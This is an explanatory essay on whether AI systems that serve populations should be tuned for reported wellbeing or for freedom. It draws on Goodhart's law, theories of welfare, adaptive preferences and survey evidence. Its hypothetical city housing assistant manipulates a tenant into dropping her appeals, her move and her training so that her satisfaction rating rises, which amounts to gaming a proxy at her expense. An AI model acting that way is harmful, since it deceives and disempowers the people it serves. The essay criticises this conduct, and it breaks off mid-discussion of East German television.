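# Measured wellbeing versus freedom as targets for AI systems that serve populations

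## The two targets and the worry about pacified populations

Social media companies, makers of chat assistants, public agencies and health services use AI to decide what large numbers of people see, hear or receive. Whoever runs such a system must decide how to judge its success, and usually does so by choosing a number and trying to raise it. Social media companies have usually chosen engagement, measured by clicks, shares and time spent. Critics often propose reported wellbeing instead, which is what people say about how their lives are going or how they feel at a given moment. Some companies and most rich-country governments now collect this data.

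People's answers to wellbeing questions can improve because their lives improve, or because they have come to expect less or no longer think about what else they might do. Optimizing an AI system hard for better answers could therefore leave a population content but less able, or less inclined, to choose, object or leave. The familiar example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which a world government keeps its citizens cheerful with conditioning and a drug called soma. One proposed remedy is to aim at people's freedom and let them pursue contentment themselves.

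### How a target acts on a system

A target is the quantity that a system's builders and operators try to raise. They can use it to train the system, to rank what each person sees, and to choose between versions of the product.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, puts under some videos: "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers can answer Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain, but they see the question only after watching seven seconds or half the video. It appears on about 0.5% of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of those, so less than one view in ten thousand yields an answer.

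Kuaishou uses those few answers to train its ranking model. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce a quantity called the loss. Kuaishou's loss is a weighted sum. One part penalises the model for ranking videos in an order that doesn't match what viewers did (watching, liking, skipping), and the other parts use viewers' answers. The weights determine how much the answers count relative to the behaviour. The trained model then scores candidate videos for each user, and the highest-scoring videos go to the top of the feed. The company tested the new version against the old one for seven days on 5.1% of its main traffic. In the two parts of the platform that the test covered, satisfaction on the questionnaire rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and watch time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%. Kuaishou then put the new version into service.

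That last step can introduce a target by itself. A company could train its models only on clicks and still be optimizing for satisfaction if it kept whichever version users said they were more satisfied with in each test.

Managers also have targets. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a post from a non-profit partly funded by Facebook, reconstructs how Facebook changed its News Feed in 2017 and 2018. Mark Zuckerberg gave the product teams a new goal, "meaningful social interactions", as a stand-in for wellbeing. A panel of thousands of users reported which content they had found meaningful, and engineers built a model to predict such reports and added its predictions to the ranking code. Users had no say in which question the panel was asked. Facebook published no account of how the change affected anyone's wellbeing.

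### What people report

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes standard questions for official surveys. Its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) includes this question on life satisfaction, answered from 0 to 10: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" For momentary mood, people keep a diary of their day and rate each activity from −3 to +3 in answer to "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?" Kuaishou's question is a third kind of measure, a satisfaction signal, in which a user rates one item, session or service.

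Different kinds of measured wellbeing can give different results. Someone may be satisfied with each of eighty videos but regret spending the evening watching them. Video ratings are also easier for engineers to use than life satisfaction. Life satisfaction changes slowly and for many reasons, so nobody can tell how one video affected it, whereas a viewer can rate a video within seconds and a model can learn to predict that rating. Companies that set out to improve lives tend to end up optimizing for satisfaction signals such as these ratings.

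The OECD also has an item for what it calls a sense of autonomy: "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life." This comes closer to freedom than the others, but it is still a self-report, and a person who has stopped wanting much could agree with it completely.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All these scores are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for the thing one cares about. A proxy can work well for years and then fail once people start working to raise it. In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the example of school tests. Test scores are a fair guide to what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but once teachers teach for the scores, the scores become a worse guide and the teaching suffers too.

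The British economist Charles Goodhart had made a similar point about monetary policy the year before, and the general principle is named after him. It is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this wording through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern. The principle does not hold in every case, and the paper shows mathematically when it does.

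They write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy, the part of the score that is unrelated to the goal or even opposed to it. They model optimisation by keeping only the cases where *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, then work out how the average of *G* changes as *m* rises.

Suppose first that the goal *G* and the discrepancy *ξ* are independent, that both follow bell curves, and that the goal varies more. As the selection threshold rises, the average of *G* among the selected cases also rises, to roughly Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*)) times the threshold. If the goal has four times the variance of the discrepancy, about four fifths of a very high score comes from the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case because the goal still improves, even though proxy and goal hardly correlate among the top scorers.

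In their second example, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, so extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The largest discrepancies also occur where the goal is lowest, so selecting for high scores selects for error. With a shape parameter of 3 for the discrepancy, doubling the threshold cuts the average value of the goal to a quarter. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier distinguished it from a weak form, in which further optimising is merely useless.

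The second example is abstract, but the worry about contented populations has the same structure. If the people who most overrate their situation are those who have learned to expect the least, then a system tuned for high ratings will favour whatever teaches people to expect little. It is hard to establish whether real wellbeing scores behave this way, because an outside observer sees only the total score, not how much of it reflects the person's situation and how much is overstatement.

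Researchers disagree about what to presume in the meantime. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that because developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, they should treat the strong form as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and cap how hard they optimise. That goes further than the theorems, which cover particular families of distributions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more modest claim that a past correlation between proxy and goal does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. It adds that not every proxy turns harmful, so designers have to test each one under the optimisation pressure it will face. This claim is better supported, and it implies that a satisfaction score that is safe under light tuning may not stay safe after years of it.

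### Option freedom, autonomy and non-domination

"Freedom" covers several things that a designer might aim at. One is option freedom, the range of things a person could actually do or bring about. A commuter who could take the bus, cycle or drive has more of it than a neighbour who can only take the bus, even if both take the bus every morning.

*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) uses an argument of Isaiah Berlin's to explain why options that nobody picks have to count toward freedom. If people were free whenever nothing blocked what they happened to want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin therefore required that every option be open, including those a person doesn't want. A satisfaction survey doesn't check which options are open, so a prisoner who has learned to like his cell will give it a good rating.

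Autonomy means acting on values and beliefs that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. A shopper might buy a coat because a shop's website falsely claims that only two are left. She could have walked away, but she acted on a belief produced by manipulation. This example blurs the line between autonomy and option freedom, because Pettit counts misleading someone about an option as a way of hindering the choice.

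Non-domination means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with a person, even power they never use. A tenant lacks it if her landlord could evict her on a whim, even if the landlord is fond of her and never would. In Pettit's image, all her doors are open, but a doorkeeper could shut them. Many people are in the same position with a platform that can close their account without appeal. Such a platform could offer a wide choice and manipulate nobody but still dominate its users, so it matters which of these freedoms a system is supposed to protect.

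### What counts as pacification

Pacification occurs when an AI system makes people less able or less inclined to choose, object or leave, while their reported wellbeing holds steady or rises.

A city might give its public-housing tenants a chat assistant for repairs and complaints, and find a year later that they rate the service more highly and file half as many formal appeals. The service may simply have improved, because the assistant gets the right plumber to the right flat and tenants have less to appeal about. Or appeals may have fallen just as much in neighbouring cities without an assistant, because people everywhere are tired and busy. That would be apathy with another cause, which only a comparison with such cities can reveal. Only a third possibility would count as pacification, in which the assistant soothes tenants so well, while never mentioning the right of appeal, that people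 with a leaking roof let the matter drop.

The number of complaints alone cannot distinguish the first case from the last. The second condition therefore has to concern whether tenants with the same leaking roof would object as readily as they did before, and whether they could.

Freely chosen deference is harder to classify. Some tenants may hand all their paperwork to the assistant because they have better things to do, and they now make fewer choices because of the system. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, accepts the kinds of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and has no wish to learn to write it. Such deference leaves readiness intact, because the person can take the decision back and would do so if the results turned bad.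 The test is less reliable when a system has spent a year shaping someone's wants, because it may also have shaped what they would endorse on reflection.

The metrics that companies use to choose between versions seldom capture any of this. Kuaishou's engineers count seven-day retention as one measure of satisfaction. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which reports a later refinement of the same ranking method, lists retention, watch time, likes and comments as its satisfaction metrics. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether people get done what they came for, but it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. People often do return to a service because it is useful, but they also return because they have lost the ability or the will to do without it, and retention figures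 don't distinguish between these reasons.

### The case for each target

The argument for targeting reported wellbeing is that people judge their own lives, so nobody else decides how much a shorter commute is worth against a quieter street. According to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), close to 90% of OECD member countries were collecting data on life satisfaction by 2023, partly because the answers can reveal discontent that income figures miss. The answers also predict behavior. People who are dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to quit, and people who are dissatisfied with their marriages are more likely to divorce. This is good evidence that the scores measure something real. It also suggests that dissatisfaction is useful, because it may help move people to leave. An AI system that eased the feeling without changing the job could keep people in jobs they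 would otherwise have left.

Freedom as a target lets people decide what a good life is, including whether to pursue high wellbeing scores. It also rules out some shortcuts to those scores. *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, discusses an extreme one, in which a powerful system told to make people happy stimulates their pleasure centres directly. One reply in the section is that the ability to shape one's own life is part of what makes a life go well, though this depends on which theory of welfare one holds. The section also gives the main objection to relying on freedom alone. People who are free to choose otherwise still make themselves miserable by procrastinating, overeating and drinking, and a system that only protected their options would not intervene. Freedom also needs a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to that proxy too. If the proxy is the number of options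 people have, a designer can raise it by adding options nobody would choose.

A developer does not have to choose between wellbeing and freedom. Askell and colleagues list the user's autonomy and the user's wellbeing as separate considerations for Claude. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Claude may voice its concern but should then fix the bug as asked. If the programmer mentions that he will lose his job unless the code works, Claude should notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

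## Is a contented but powerless person well off?

Imagine a tenant in a city that has tuned its housing assistant to raise satisfaction. Five years ago she rated her life 6 out of 10. She was saving to move closer to her sister, training as an electrician in the evenings, and appealing whenever the city took too long over a repair. Over many friendly conversations, the assistant encouraged her to let these things go. Her training place has since lapsed, the city has closed its transfer list, and she has forgotten that tenants can appeal. She now sincerely rates her life 8 out of 10.

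Whether a contented but powerless person is well off depends on what makes a life good for the person living it, which philosophers call wellbeing or welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides the main theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

### Pleasure and life satisfaction

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, a pleasure's value depended on its duration and intensity. If the tenant's days are more pleasant than before and will stay that way, Bentham would have to count her as better off. Her lost options matter only if using them would have brought her more pleasure. Because hedonists care about how she actually feels, he would change his mind if she had answered 8 only to be polite.

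John Stuart Mill's version leaves more room for doubt. Mill thought some pleasures were better in kind than others, and he left the ranking to people who had experienced both. The tenant used to enjoy wiring a room correctly. If people who have enjoyed both that and a soothing chat prefer the wiring, she may have lost more than she gained.

On the life-satisfaction view, people do well to the extent that they judge their own lives favourably. The tenant is better off on this view, because she rates her life more highly and only her own rating counts. *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* quotes the psychologist Michael Argyle's blunt version of the idea: "If people say they are happy then they are happy." But the tenant's standards have changed along with her life. When she rated her life a 6, she was comparing it with one that included a move, a trade and a responsive landlord. Now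 she rates it an 8 and expects none of them. Even if we defer to her judgement, we still have to decide which of the two judgements to use.

The wording of a survey question may also determine whether the answers can reflect what a contented but powerless person has lost. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, tested how ordinary people apply wellbeing terms. Mental states mattered far more than outward conditions for every term. For about two thirds of participants, outward conditions made no difference to whether someone was "happy", but they made substantially more difference to whether someone was "doing well" or had a "good life".

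### The experience machine

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known objection to judging a life by how it feels. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. In a later version, the choice is for life, the user forgets having made it, and everyone else may plug in too, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others.

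If only experiences contribute to wellbeing, people would do best by plugging into Nozick's experience machine, which offers better experiences than life does. Most people think they would be worse off plugged in. Nozick's explanation was that people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that the fact that most people value reality doesn't prove that it is valuable, any more than the popularity of wealth proves that everyone should want it. The argument works only if the value of reality best explains why people refuse to plug in.

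In 2010, Felipe De Brigard offered another explanation: people prefer whatever life they are used to. He told 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in a machine, and asked if they wanted to leave. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. Half did when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 54% did when he gave no description. De Brigard still appeals to this preference for the status quo in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the prison result, which makes the reversal look much larger than it was.

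De Brigard's version has the opposite flaw to Nozick's, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. He gave Nozick's version to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. He then asked other students to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had most of his good times there. About 55% recommended the machine, roughly 40 percentage points more than had chosen it in the first group. Weijers later attributed 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. Status quo bias therefore seems real, but it explains less than a third of the difference.

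Weijers's surveys also allow a comparison between real and apparent freedom, though he didn't design them for it. In a 2011 version, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students (60%) recommended it for Boris. In the later version, people only felt as though their decisions were autonomous, and 55% recommended it. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size between two such groups, so the comparison provides no evidence that real choice mattered much to these students.

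Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable than his real one, so a student could value reality and still advise him to give it up. In Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), the two lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The survey didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. But participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 would have given that answer. A better objection is that choosing reality meant giving up no happiness, so anyone even slightly unsure that pleasure is all that matters should choose it. Together, the two surveys suggest that most people give reality some weight but that enough pleasure can outweigh it.

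Much of that weight may come from attachment to family and friends. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked 140 American adults whether accepting a permanent place in an experience machine would be best for them, and 42% thought it would. In a group of 101 who read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68% thought so. The machine supplied enhanced copies of those people in both scenarios, so some people who refused the first offer apparently wanted to stay with the real ones.

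An assistant that makes a tenant content is more like a pill that improves how life feels without changing what she perceives than a machine that replaces her world with a simulation. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested such scenarios in 2018, some 53% of people favoured the pill and 29% the machine. Kelly Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a whole population connected to a machine that gives pure pleasure, and only 5.3% considered this a good future to aim for. People may accept for themselves a contentment that they would not want for everyone, though the two scenarios differ in too many ways to be sure. Inglis's participants may have been making a moral judgement, or may have found the bliss disgusting.

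These surveys are small, and many used only students. They weaken the claim that the experience machine refutes hedonism, but they don't show that hedonism is true. They also make it harder to interpret what the tenant says about her own life. If people tend to favour the life they already have, her reluctance to return to her old life is weak evidence that the new one is better.

### Getting what one wants

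Desire theorists hold that people do well when what they want actually happens. If the assistant falsely tells the tenant that the roof is sound, her desire for a sound roof is still unfulfilled, however pleased she feels. But she also no longer wants to move, qualify or appeal, and if only present desires count, she is better off than when those desires went unmet. A theorist who looks at her whole life can count the old ambitions against the new contentment, but then has to decide how much weight to give an abandoned desire.

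A common repair is to ask what the tenant would want if she knew all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the need for it with an orphan who grew up training to be a monk. He is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener but stays, because he has no idea what either life would be like. The tenant similarly doesn't know about appeals. If she would want to use them once she knew, the informed-desire theorist can deny that her present life is the best one for her.

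This repair deals only with ignorance. If the assistant has changed what the tenant cares about, she could learn everything about an electrician's life and still not want it. John Rawls's example was a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. On the informed-desire view, counting grass is the best life for the mathematician. The view also faces a difficulty if the tenant would want the training once informed but doesn't want it now. On this view, people benefit only when they get something they actually desire, so simply giving her a place would not benefit her.

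### Preferences that shrink to fit

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster gave the standard account of how such wants arise in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called the result an adaptive preference. A psychological process that the fox isn't aware of stops him wanting the grapes, which spares him frustration. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country will probably still prefer it when a flat in the city comes up, whereas someone who prefers the country because they had no alternative is more likely to change their mind.

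The fox stopped wanting the grapes after he lost them, whereas the assistant talked the tenant out of her wishes before her options lapsed, so her case is partly one of manipulation. But another of Elster's points applies to both cases. If people want something while they are free to do otherwise, a lack of alternatives cannot explain why they want it. Open options therefore help anyone interpreting a satisfaction score, because they rule out one way the score could be misleading.

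Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, used people's adaptation to hardship to argue against measuring wellbeing by pleasure or desire at all. He wrote of beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they could not otherwise bear their lives. He also cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. A health service that allocated its budget by complaints would have spent nearly all of it on the widowers.

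The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to answer Sen's objection while leaving the judgement to the person concerned. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he proposed that wellbeing is authentic happiness, meaning satisfaction with one's life that is informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is informed if learning more about one's circumstances would not overturn it, and autonomous if the standards behind it were not set by manipulation or conditioning. The tenant's rating of 8 probably fails both tests, because she doesn't know about appeals and the assistant reshaped her expectations. Sumner would still presume that most people's reports are authentic until there is reason to doubt them.

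This is the most useful of the subjective theories for the tenant's case, since it explains what is wrong with her score without appealing to anyone else's idea of a good life. But it gives no figure to replace the 8, so a city that accepted it would know to distrust the score but wouldn't know whether the tenant's true position was a 7 or a 3.

### Goods she no longer asks for

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples, and some philosophers add autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. The tenant has lost something of value if autonomy is on the list, though her extra pleasure may partly make up for it; otherwise, she could be better off overall. To avoid the charge of élitism, some theorists count a good only if the person also enjoys or desires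 it. That brings back the original problem, because the tenant's autonomy stops counting once she stops caring about it.

Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, the real opportunities people have to do or be things they have reason to value. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. By this standard the tenant is worse off in several respects, even though she doesn't mind, because she can no longer move, learn the trade or contest a decision. Losing one of forty brands of detergent would not count in the same way. Sen left the choice of important capabilities largely to public discussion. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten, which includes planning one's own life and taking part in the political decisions that govern it.

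Sen also distinguished the wellbeing a person achieves from the freedom to achieve it. Someone using his approach could therefore accept that the tenant feels well and still hold that the city has deprived her of a freedom it owed her.

### The charge of paternalism

If a city can discount what its tenants say they want, officials may overrule people for their own good. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Serene Khader, describes this dilemma in cases of oppression. Oppressed people act on preferences they have adapted to their circumstances, in ways that help keep the oppression going, yet it seems cruel to take away what they say they prefer.

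A diagnosis of adaptive preferences can also be wrong. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees that the girl's survival depends on marriage to a man with money. An outsider might conclude that the mother has come to approve of such marriages, when she may hate them and be choosing the less terrible of two options. Harriet Baber argues more generally that much of what looks like adaptation is rational choice under constraint, a view that *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* contrasts with Nussbaum's. In such cases, the remedy is to offer better options rather than correct the person's values.

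Nussbaum admits in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* that her list of capabilities goes against many preferences women have about their own lives. She answers in part that governments should secure capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. On this view, the city would restore the tenant's right to appeal and tell her about it, but would not make her use it. This removes most of the coercion, though someone still has to decide which options are worth paying for.

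Khader replies that a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably revise it after reflection and under better conditions. A person can have such a preference without being irrational or lacking a will of her own. She may have adapted in one part of her life and be clear-headed in the rest. Khader treats a diagnosis of adaptive preference as a suspicion that gives outsiders a reason to talk with the people affected, who should then help decide what changes, if any.

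That seems a good answer for a development agency that can talk with the people of a village. It is harder to apply to a system with millions of users, especially if the system discussing people's preferences with them also shaped those preferences. But Khader's third condition suggests a practical check, which is to reopen the options, make sure people know about them, and see whether their preferences change.

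### Is freedom only a means?

Richard Layard, a British economist who has long urged governments to make happiness their aim, would object to much of this. In *Happiness* (2005), he argues that happiness is the ultimate good and that other goods, such as health and freedom, matter because of what they do for it. He reasons that people can explain why health matters by saying that illness is miserable, and why freedom matters by saying that slavery and imprisonment are miserable, but can give no further reason why misery matters.

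The position is also useful in practice, because a city deciding between a new bus route and a better appeals process needs a common scale, and happiness provides one. A hedonist can explain why some freedoms matter more than others, since losing the right to leave one's job makes people far more unhappy than losing a brand of detergent. They can even explain why freedom seems valuable in itself. People generally get more pleasure from activities when they aren't pursuing pleasure directly, so valuing independence for its own sake could make them happier. And if the tenant will never regret what she lost, anyone who calls her worse off has to point to a harm she will never feel.

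One reply is that people can want things other than happiness for their own sake. A woman who wants to run her own life may have no further reason for wanting it. Most of Rowland's participants chose the real life even though it would make Boris no happier, and in most of their explanations they treated reality as mattering in itself. Layard can answer that these intuitions are unreliable, but his own starting point, that happiness is obviously good, is also an intuition.

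A more damaging reply accepts that freedom is only a means to happiness. Freedom makes people happier largely because they mind losing it, and the survey evidence for this link comes from people who still mind. If an assistant stops tenants from minding, the link no longer holds for them. A government following Layard's principle then has less reason to protect their right of appeal, just when they have stopped defending it themselves.

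Layard could still object to what happened to the tenant, because her contentment is fragile. If the city raises her rent or switches the assistant off, she will have no trade or transfer list to fall back on, and she no longer knows that she can appeal. Her freedom protected her against such changes, but her satisfaction score didn't reflect the value of that protection while nothing went wrong. People's freedom to complain and leave also helps reveal mistakes in the score. Even people who care only about happiness therefore have good reason to protect freedom from a system that maximises reported happiness. They would still disagree with defenders of freedom about a population whose contentment was certain to last, though no real city could guarantee that.

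### Satisfying a desire that the system produced

The assistant may also have given the tenant new wants, such as a chat every evening, which it then satisfies. A case described by the British philosopher Derek Parfit shows why this adds little to her wellbeing. A drug gives no pleasure but leaves the user with a strong desire for another dose each morning, and considerable suffering if none comes. The drug is free and will never run out. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, addiction would improve a person's life, because it would create a strong desire every day and satisfy it. Yet almost nobody would see a reason to start. Each dose only removes a need that the drug created, and the tenant's chats may do the same. If she enjoys them, the enjoyment is a real benefit, but a hedonist would count it because it is pleasant, not because it satisfies a desire.

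Produced desires also make satisfaction unreliable evidence of welfare. Economists treat people's choices as a guide to their welfare because they assume that wants arise independently of what satisfies them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems may become very good at "satisfying wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", and proposes judging them by the lasting capabilities they give people. When one system influences both what people want and what they receive, a high rate of satisfaction shows only that the two match. The system can achieve that match by giving people more of what they want or by teaching them to want what it already provides.

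Such desires may still count for something, since all desires have causes. A good piano teacher produces a love of music that the pupil didn't have before. But the pupil knows what the teacher is trying to do, and she can stop for a month to find out whether she misses playing. The tenant could also give up her evening chats for a month, but she can't compare them with the evening classes they replaced, because she no longer has a place in the classes.

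## How far survey answers track freedom

Large surveys find that people who feel free to run their own lives tend to rate those lives highly. This gives some support to the idea that a developer could target reported wellbeing and protect freedom as a by-product. If losing freedom reliably lowered reported wellbeing, a system that narrowed people's options would lower its own score, and its operators would notice. But nobody was trying to maximize contentment in the surveyed populations at the time, and in some cases people have become more content with a government that still denied them basic freedoms.

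### Freer countries report higher life satisfaction

The polling company Gallup typically asks about 1,000 people per country each year to place their lives on a ladder, where 0 is the worst possible life for them and 10 the best. It also asks whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with their "freedom to choose what you do with your life". The World Happiness Report (2026), an annual study built on these polls, compares the national averages for 155 countries between 2005 and 2025, taking account of differences in income, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, generosity and corruption.

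With those held equal, a country where the share of people satisfied with their freedom is ten percentage points higher scores about 0.15 points higher on the ladder, with a margin of error from roughly 0.10 to 0.21. In the same equation, a doubling of income per head goes with about 0.2 points, which is about as much as a rise from 70% to 83% in the share of people satisfied with their freedom.

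Between 1981 and 2007, reported happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. A major reason seems to be that people gained more free choice as their countries grew richer, more democratic and more tolerant. In the World and European Values Surveys, people's sense of choice and control over their lives predicts their life satisfaction better than health, employment, income, marriage or religion does, both within countries and between them.

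Gallup's freedom question is a satisfaction rating, so cheerful people may rate both their freedom and their lives highly. The World Happiness Report checks for this by splitting each country's respondents at random and using one half's answers about freedom and the other matters Gallup asks them to judge to predict the other half's ladder scores. The coefficients shrink by less than 6%, so individual temperament explains little of the link between freedom and ladder scores. But the split cannot remove influences that affect a whole country at once, as a feed or assistant that most of the population uses every day would. It also doesn't show whether freedom improves people's lives or the reverse, since people whose lives are going well may feel freer as a result.

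### Why the link could break under an optimiser

In the years these surveys cover, freedom changed for ordinary reasons such as elections, wars and economic growth. Nobody was searching for the easiest way to raise the ladder score. By searching, an optimiser may find ways of raising it that were rare in those years.

A second equation in the World Happiness Report gives a rough idea of how mood and freedom trade off in the ladder score. When people's emotions on the previous day are added, about half of the link between freedom and the ladder disappears. The editors interpret this to mean that freedom makes people's days more pleasant, and that pleasant days raise their opinion of their lives. In this equation, ten percentage points more "yes" answers about laughter, enjoyment and doing interesting things go with a ladder score 0.22 points higher, while ten points less satisfaction with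 freedom goes with a score only 0.07 points lower. A system that raised a country's mood by ten points could therefore let satisfaction with freedom fall by 29 points without changing the ladder score.

Those figures describe differences between countries, so they don't predict what would happen if conditions within a country changed. But any system whose score depends on several things could make the same trade, offsetting a loss of freedom with an improvement in something else. People could care about freedom as much as they do now and still report the same overall satisfaction.

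People might also come to care less about freedom. Some evidence suggests that people who attribute results to their own effort and skill get more satisfaction from freedom than those who attribute them to fate. If so, a system that persuaded its users that little was up to them would weaken the link between their freedom and their satisfaction, and satisfaction scores would be less likely to reveal a loss of freedom. This is plausible, but no published survey appears to have tested it.

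### What people would trade for freedom

Another approach is to ask people how much freedom matters to them compared with satisfaction. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, listed 136 aspects of a good life drawn from philosophy, psychology and economics. They then gave about 4,600 American adults a series of imaginary choices between two options that differed on two to six of these aspects over the next four years. One option might offer somewhat better health and the other slightly more control over one's life. Respondents said which they preferred and how strongly. In some scenarios they chose for themselves, and in others they voted on a policy that would affect everyone in the country.

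Because a computer picked the aspects at random, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices. A weight of 0.32 means switching an aspect from strongly favouring one option to strongly favouring the other moved the average preference by 32% of the answer scale.

| Aspect | Weight in personal choices | Weight in policy votes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of oneself and one's family | 0.46 | 0.33 |
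| Many options in life and freedom to choose among them | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Satisfaction with one's life | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Not being lied to, deceived or betrayed | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Sense of control over one's life | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| How happy one feels | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Place on a ladder from worst to best possible life | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Freedom of speech and political participation | not offered | 0.29 |
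| Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power | not offered | 0.39 |

When people chose for themselves, having options counted about as much as being satisfied with life. When they voted on policy, it counted almost twice as much, a gap too large to put down to chance. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, which is the item closest to non-domination, received the highest weight of all 131 aspects in the policy votes. Since the instructions told respondents to treat everything unlisted as equal, these weights suggest that people value freedom beyond the satisfaction it brings them. A government or company that tracked only life satisfaction would leave out something the public says it would give up other things to have.

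The low weight on the ladder question is surprising because the World Happiness Report uses that question to rank countries. Benjamin and colleagues had expected it to do well, and they suspect that some people read it as asking about their rank relative to others.

One reason to be careful with these numbers is that the choices were imaginary. Another is that respondents gave negative weights to social status and to power over other people, although plenty of other research finds that people want status. They may have been describing the preferences they would like to have, which could also have inflated the weight on freedom. Rankings also differed by age. Having options ranked fifth of the 108 aspects that appeared in both kinds of scenario among respondents over 45, but 35th in younger respondents' personal choices.

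Benjamin and colleagues propose that governments use such weights to build an index, multiplying each aspect of people's lives by its weight and adding up the results. The weights would stay fixed for a period, as prices do in a measure of real consumption, before governments re-estimated them. If the weights were fixed before an AI system began influencing a population, a loss of options would lower the index even if people had stopped minding. Once statisticians re-estimated the weights, freedom would count for less and the index would omit much of the loss.

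### West German television in East Germany

The best-documented case of people growing more content under an unfree government comes from the last years of East Germany. Most East Germans could receive West German television, which carried uncensored news as well as entertainment. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) found in *Opium for the Masses* that this access made East Germans more content and more supportive of the communist government, though many political scientists had assumed that it undermined the government.

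One study used surveys that the East German authorities had kept secret. Between November 1988 and February 1989, the state's Central Institute for Youth Research questioned 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly students, apprentices and young workers, with an average age of 23. Respondents filled in unmarked forms in groups and put them in a sealed urn, so they could see that nobody would trace their answers.

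Viewers and non-viewers showed almost no difference in support for the government. But people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch Western programmes, which could hide any increase in support that watching caused. Comparing districts helps avoid this problem, because the Dresden district, in the south-east, was too far from the Western transmitters and behind too many hills to get a usable signal. There, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, against 2% in the other seven districts. Where people lived therefore affected whether they watched, roughly as random assignment would.

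The calculation divides the difference in answers between Dresden and the other districts by the difference in viewing. If support were 0.12 points higher outside Dresden, and the share of people who watched were 60 percentage points higher, television would have raised support by 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2 points among the people whose viewing depended on where they lived. This works only if Dresden was otherwise like the rest of the country. Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden did not stand out from the other districts on 24 social and economic measures, including housing, pollution and consumer spending, or in the results of the 1946 elections. Few people had moved to get a better signal, since East Germans changed county about once in a lifetime.

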